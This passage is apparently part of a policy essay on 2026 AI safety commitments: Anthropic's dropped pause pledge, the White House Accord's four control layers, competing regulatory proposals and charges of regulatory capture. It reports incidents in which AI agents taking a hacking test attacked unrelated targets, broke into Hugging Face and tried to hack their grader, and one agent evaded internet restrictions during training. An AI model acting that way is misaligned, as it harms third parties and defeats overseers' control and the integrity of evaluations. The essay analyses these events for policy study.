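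Critics largely accept this description of competition but draw the opposite conclusion. Gallagher argues that the pledge failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that all developers therefore need outside rules. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since investors would not tolerate limits that reduced their returns. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the change in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which included support for SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

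*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the company against the charge of breaking its word by pointing out that it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the pledge was unconditional, but it also means that the original concession was smaller than it sounded.

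A company that made the pledge only to avoid a law would have had good reason to drop it in 2026, because strict federal rules had become less likely and California had already passed a law that did not require a pause. But a sincerely cautious company might have done the same, because stopping would by then have meant giving up more revenue and falling further behind competitors. Anthropic also said openly that it was weakening the commitment, which a company trying to reassure legislators would be unlikely to do.

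### What the new policy has delivered

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report in some circumstances. The company has done at least some of this. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal on testing its defences against misuse nearly three months early.

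Anthropic faced a harder test on 10 November 2026, when it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on existing ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares the announcement with the company's earlier statements. In the August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration below the threshold, which is a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

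Outside review clearly gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. But meeting the threshold calls for more monitoring of Anthropic's own research, ambitious security projects and further reports, and doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop. The promises to delay depend on evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

### When a competitor's conduct loosens the rules

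Other developers had reserved similar freedom earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned more vaguely, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

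A clause like this isn't necessarily an excuse, since a conditional promise can encourage restraint in others, as in Han and colleagues' racing model. But real developers, unlike those in the model, have to judge one another from public documents, and Wang and colleagues found that most signatories had published no evidence of how they protect their model weights.

The clauses could also set off a chain of withdrawals. Suppose a company outside the agreement releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. One developer relaxes its rules in response, and a second then cites both companies to justify relaxing its own. Each developer has followed its own policy, but the public has lost all the protection. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the competitor would slow this down if outsiders could verify it. The promises are weakest when a reckless developer appears, which is when legislators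 would most want a law.

### Were the broken promises the costly ones?

Companies that make unenforceable promises to prevent a law are likely to keep the easy, visible ones and drop the demanding ones. Some of the scores on the White House commitments fit this prediction. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, and all 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, or for testing models for all the listed dangers.

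Cost and self-interest don't explain all the scores. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, though firms of this size could easily have afforded to. Half scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such schemes work better when people know about them. Protecting model weights had the lowest score of any commitment, even though it serves a company's own interests. Secrecy probably explains that better than cost does.

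Anthropic's pledge is the best example in favour of the prediction. The company kept the protections it could introduce at what it called "reasonable costs", and removed the promise that might have forced it to stop while others continued. That promise had never required a pause before Anthropic removed it. The releases by xAI and OpenAI also support the prediction, since a stricter reading of either company's framework would have meant delaying a product.

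But Anthropic later accepted a delay that it had not promised. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore drop a burdensome promise and still take on some of the burden, at a time and for a length that it chooses.

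The data are too limited to establish a general pattern. Wang and colleagues did not estimate how burdensome each promise would be, and the later breaches are a handful of cases that critics picked out. Kept promises are also harder to notice than broken ones, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model may never disclose that it exists. A proper test would require ranking the promises by burden before seeing the results, then checking what the companies did rather than what they published.

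## The AI safety offers of July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. They attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the software grading them. Little damage resulted. Anthropic and other developers then reported similar but less severe incidents.

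Over the next five months the leading developers asked for binding laws, signed a voluntary agreement and delayed some of their own work.

### From the break-in to the Accord

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules. He wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI's proposals included common testing protocols, incident reports, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and compulsory checks of a model's behaviour before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

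OpenAI also backed four Californian bills, some of which it had lobbied against. They included SB 813, on independent evaluation of AI, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. The governor had signed two of the four the day before OpenAI published its statement. Endorsing those two, at least, conceded very little, because the company could no longer stop them.

Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers slow down without stopping. He wrote that since about the summer AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, might outpace people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

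Anthropic committed at once to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He warned that parts of the second step were legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down risk an antitrust suit. The cigarette makers had asked for protection from such suits in 1969.

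Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let in evaluators too, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown.

The agreement among executives did not extend to Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might lead to rules that let the industry police itself. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, preferred a "partnership" with the companies.

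On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump at the White House to sign the Accord. The same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on access to AI models before their release.

### Four layers and no penalty

The Accord runs to about 300 words. Each company agrees to four layers of control, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

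1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
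4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The document has no penalties and, when signed, had no deadlines. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to work on shared standards. Until they agree on those standards, each company has considerable control over who examines it and how.

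AI Central, a newsletter critical of the leading developers, argues that every signatory already had all four layers, so the Accord would only commit them to continue what they were doing. This is probably close to true of the first two layers. The third, outside evaluation, is a larger concession than it looks, at least on paper, because legislators in California and New York had tried and failed to make it compulsory.

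The Accord is vague about later legislation. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that the companies are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. A company that wanted only to head off a law would be unlikely to suggest one unless it expected the law to copy the Accord. AI Central thinks the signatories did expect this. They would have written the rules themselves and could already comply with them, while smaller developers would have to build the same compliance systems from scratch.

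A voluntary promise may have some legal force if a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might act against a developer that announced outside audits and never held them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a way to combine flexible self-regulation with real enforcement. But it notes that a new developer that never signed would have broken no promise, and that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", what the sanctions would be, or whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit. The Institute worries that this vagueness gives the executive branch wide freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

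On 30 September the FTC revealed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks over how they contained their agents and disclosed incidents. The companies may therefore have signed partly to make a good impression on an agency that was already investigating them, much as American manufacturers seem to have joined the 33/50 programme in the hope of gentler inspections.

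### A new Congress and two essays

Two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* on OpenAI's policy plans for after the vote and predicted "a harsher Washington" for AI companies. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

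The main bill for the new majority to build on is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan was reworking it in November and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build better AI.

A stricter law had become more plausible but was far from certain. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they would normally need to end a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

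On 30 November the two leading developers published essays within hours of each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole field. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he wanted the government to be able to halt a model temporarily if it was too powerful to contain.

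OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also calls for limits on how far AI should surpass people. It proposes that a developer should have to prove it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each new threshold of ability. Thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The essay calls for shared standards but gives government no part in setting or enforcing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Outsiders cannot yet verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code.

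On 3 December, after meeting the signatories, the administration announced deadlines for the Accord. CNA (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. If a signatory still had to form a team in December, AI Central was wrong to claim that it was already doing everything it had signed up to in September. The deadlines also make a broken promise easier to detect, since a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed one. But they appeared in a White House statement, so the FTC may find it harder to treat them as the companies' own promises to the public.

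### What they signed and what they asked for

OpenAI told Congress that voluntary commitments were inadequate. Twenty days later, Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the Accord, a voluntary commitment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had asked governments to require outside evaluators, also signed it. The table compares the Accord with what the two companies wanted in law.

| | The Accord | OpenAI's request, 9 September | Anthropic's proposals, September and November |
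|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Mandatory for the most capable models | Mandatory |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator who works with the company | Independent assessment under common protocols | Evaluators inside the company, and tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Before release | The company monitors its own models | Compulsory evaluation of the model's behaviour | Testers could block training or release |
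| After an incident | The company fixes the problem and the board oversees this | Incident reports, and written notice if a model evades controls | Embedded evaluators report incidents |
| AI used to build AI | No limit | A main reason for wanting binding rules | A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days |

A company can consistently sign a weak agreement while asking for a strong law, because it may want better practice until the law passes. Refusing an invitation from the president also has drawbacks. Amodei had argued for pursuing both voluntary standards and laws before the Accord. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should develop voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route".

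But the weak Accord can still hurt the case for the stronger FRONTIER Act, whatever the signatories intended. A legislator who opposes the Act can now say that the companies already have auditors and board committees. In surveys by Malhotra and colleagues, people lost interest in a law mainly when every company had joined the alternative, and every major American developer has joined the Accord.

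### Fourteen days instead of ninety

Anthropic adopted part of its proposed law without waiting for Congress. It postponed pre-training (the first and longest stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any advanced new model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the company's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it recommends for everyone. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, treats the gap as a sign of the pressure on developers to keep up with one another. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

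A hypothetical example shows why a company might volunteer one figure and ask for the other. If a developer finishes three models a year, and each makes its research 20 per cent faster than the previous one did, it loses a fifth of a day's work for every day it waits.

| Wait for each new model | Work lost in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 8 days |
| 60 days | 36 days |
| 90 days | 54 days |

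Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company waited 90 days while its rivals did not, it could lose most of a two-month lead in a year. If the law made them all wait, their order would change much less. The 14-day wait sets a company back so little by comparison that offering it is almost no evidence of whether the company could bear the longer one. In the terms of the signalling models, a company that was bluffing could easily offer it.

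The six-week delay is a more convincing sacrifice. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, and nothing in the remaining policy is known to have required the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work has commercial value, but a company in a close race might have preferred to do it without a delay. Outsiders can't check how ready the new model was in November, and some of the delay may have been unavoidable.

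### A reaction to the break-in

The simplest explanation for the offers is that the incidents frightened or embarrassed companies. Several of the terms fit this well. The Accord mentions models that hack into other systems, and OpenAI asked for written notice whenever a model gets around its security controls, which OpenAI's own agents had just done. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

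The dates fit less well, because both companies were asking for legislation before July. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Altman visited members of Congress in June to promote mandatory review of new models. By then, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to a tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AFP called OpenAI's September statement a reversal, which was true for some of the Californian bills, but the company had changed its public position on national rules earlier.

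After the incident, OpenAI seems to have asked for more oversight. In June it proposed that a government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models, but ruled out giving the office the power to "approve or block deployments", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September it called for compulsory evaluation "gates" before release. The word "gates" suggests that a model could be refused release, although OpenAI did not specify who would decide.

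The pauses also had different causes. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its agents evaded restrictions on internet access during a training run, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost". It was a response to an incident, and would have been prudent even if no legislator had been watching. Anthropic's delay came in November, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. If he is right, the incidents of that summer may have changed his general view of the risk, but they can't explain why the company acted when it did.

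### Heading off a stricter law

The Accord looks fairly like a pre-emptive concession, though a late one, since the companies signed it after months of bad news and with several bills in Congress. Most of what they promised was already their practice. They kept their core interest, the freedom to decide when to train and release a model, and they can withdraw if they accept some bad publicity. The comparison is weaker on the threat of legislation. In September Congress had no consensus on any bill and one had just failed, so the companies had more reason to worry about the next Congress than the current one.

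OpenAI's timetable is consistent with such a worry. In September it wanted a law passed before December, while Republicans would still control both chambers. Many Democrats had said in June that they would rather wait until after the election, when they might have more say over the final bill. A company that expected a stricter Congress in January would want a law before then, but so would one that thought AI was quickly becoming dangerous. The date alone doesn't show which reason OpenAI had.

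The terms of OpenAI's offers are more informative. In June the company wanted a national law that would displace state laws on the same risks, and it backed the Senate talks that Anthropic distrusted. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was also helping to fund a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited amounts of money, that campaigned to displace state AI laws. His donations are not company policy, and OpenAI also described its support for strong state laws as a way to build a national standard from below. Still, the pattern suggests that OpenAI accepted regulation and was trying to choose which government would write it. In its essay after the Democratic victory, OpenAI asked developers to agree on standards and did not mention a law, although it had demanded one in September and might have been expected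 to call for it more strongly.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked for an even stricter law once a stricter one had become more likely. Amodei argued that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Someone trying to avoid a law would have little reason to write these passages, which appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

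A company can risk little by asking for a very strict law if the president is likely to veto it. It is reasonable to suspect this of Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 raises much the same doubt. But Amodei's proposal would be harder to disown than a passing remark. If Trahan's bill reaches a vote in 2027 with a waiting period in it, Anthropic will have to support it, ask for amendments or explain itself. Its lobbying on that bill will be better evidence of its sincerity than the essay.

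### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. By September 2026, critics close to the White House were accusing OpenAI of the same. They argued that both companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has called the companies' safety campaign an attempt to build a moat, according to AI Central.

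The argument holds even if the companies are telling the truth about the danger. An audit that costs $10 million a year would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $20 billion, but it would take a fifth of the budget of a developer that spends $50 million a year. Every large company therefore has an interest in expensive rules of this kind, whether or not it believes in them.

OpenAI answered that a national framework should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, and that nobody should use it to restrict open models, which people can download and adapt. Amodei mentioned the accusation of capture in his September essay, but only as one of the things Anthropic had put up with for supporting regulation. He answered it more fully with the terms he proposed in November, which would leave lawsuits and stricter state laws in place. Such rules give an established company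 much less shelter than one national standard that replaces them.

OpenAI's answer works for start-ups, since a small company making an ordinary product would pay nothing, but it is weaker over time. OpenAI wants rules that depend on what a model can do, not on the size of its developer. Training a model of a given ability tends to get cheaper, so in a few years a small developer may be able to build a model as capable as today's most powerful one. Unless legislators keep raising the threshold, the rules will cover more than a handful of companies, and the added companies will be those for which an audit is expensive.

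The waiting period does not fit the charge well, because a leader that wanted to use regulation to stay ahead would probably choose a different rule. A company whose new models are especially good at speeding up research would lose the most work from the wait, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with AI's help. In the invented example, a rival whose new models made research only 10 per cent faster would lose half as much.

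Export controls fit it better. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported three bills to tighten restrictions on selling American chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The bills would slow their Chinese competitors and cost the two companies little directly. Such controls also have a serious security rationale, just as the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons that DuPont supported had an environmental one.

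Some sceptics suspected that Amodei's September essay was advertising for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic sold the shares in mid-November, two weeks before the second essay. By then the company already had its money, and announcing a six-week delay was a risk because its shares had recently been falling. The shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise at least suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

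### Afraid and unable to stop alone

The remaining explanation is that executives believe their own warnings about the danger but think that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. This would explain why companies ask for much stricter limits than they adopt. Developers in the racing model by Han and colleagues face the same problem, and OpenAI describes it when it complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

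This explanation fits Anthropic's conduct in November better than the others. It predicts that a company will take a small step alone, ask for the law to require a larger one of everybody, and be open about the gap between the two. It would also explain why both companies asked for rules before the July incident, since they were already worried about AI that builds AI.

It is also dangerously convenient, because a company can justify almost any amount of speed by pointing to a competitor, and nobody outside can tell whether it would slow down if the competitor did. One partial test is to look at promises that the main rival has matched. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to embedded evaluators, so letting them in should not have put either company at much of a disadvantage. Yet Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received the full access an employee would have, because the companies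 want to protect their intellectual property. Trade secrets are a competitive worry too, so the race may be part of the reason, but the companies knew they had secrets when they made the promise.

Amodei proposes slowing down but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Amodei's fears, objects that he gives no reason to think the company would recognise when to stop. The objection is strong because a company in a race has a strong incentive to keep believing that its next model is safe.

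The six signatories may have had different reasons for signing. Meta and Nvidia signed the same Accord as Anthropic, and it was a good deal for a company that wanted neither a slowdown nor a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed it as a reason for people to have more confidence in the technology.

### The government's own reasons

The administration had its own motives for the Accord, and five weeks before an election they may have mattered more than the companies'. Polls showed that the public was worried about AI, but Trump opposed a slowdown and many in his party opposed regulation. A signing ceremony let him respond to the public's worry without supporting either.

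Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this reading, the government was itself making a pre-emptive concession. It offered voters a visible set of controls that the companies had signed, to protect its core interest in rapid development with no new federal law.

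Trump refused to slow down, but his administration did not ignore the risk. In June, despite objections from some of his own officials, he had signed an order suggesting that developers give the government their newest models for a 30-day review before release. That was a month before the break-in became public and five months before the vote, so at least some people in the administration wanted closer scrutiny of new models for reasons other than the election.

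A month after the November election, officials called the companies back and set deadlines, the first of which fall just before the new Congress meets in January. This counts somewhat against a purely electoral motive, since officials could have dropped the Accord once the vote was over. But the election had also given the administration a new reason to make the Accord work. From January, a Democratic majority would be able to hold hearings and send bills to the president, who would find a veto easier to defend if every major developer had already hired an auditor.
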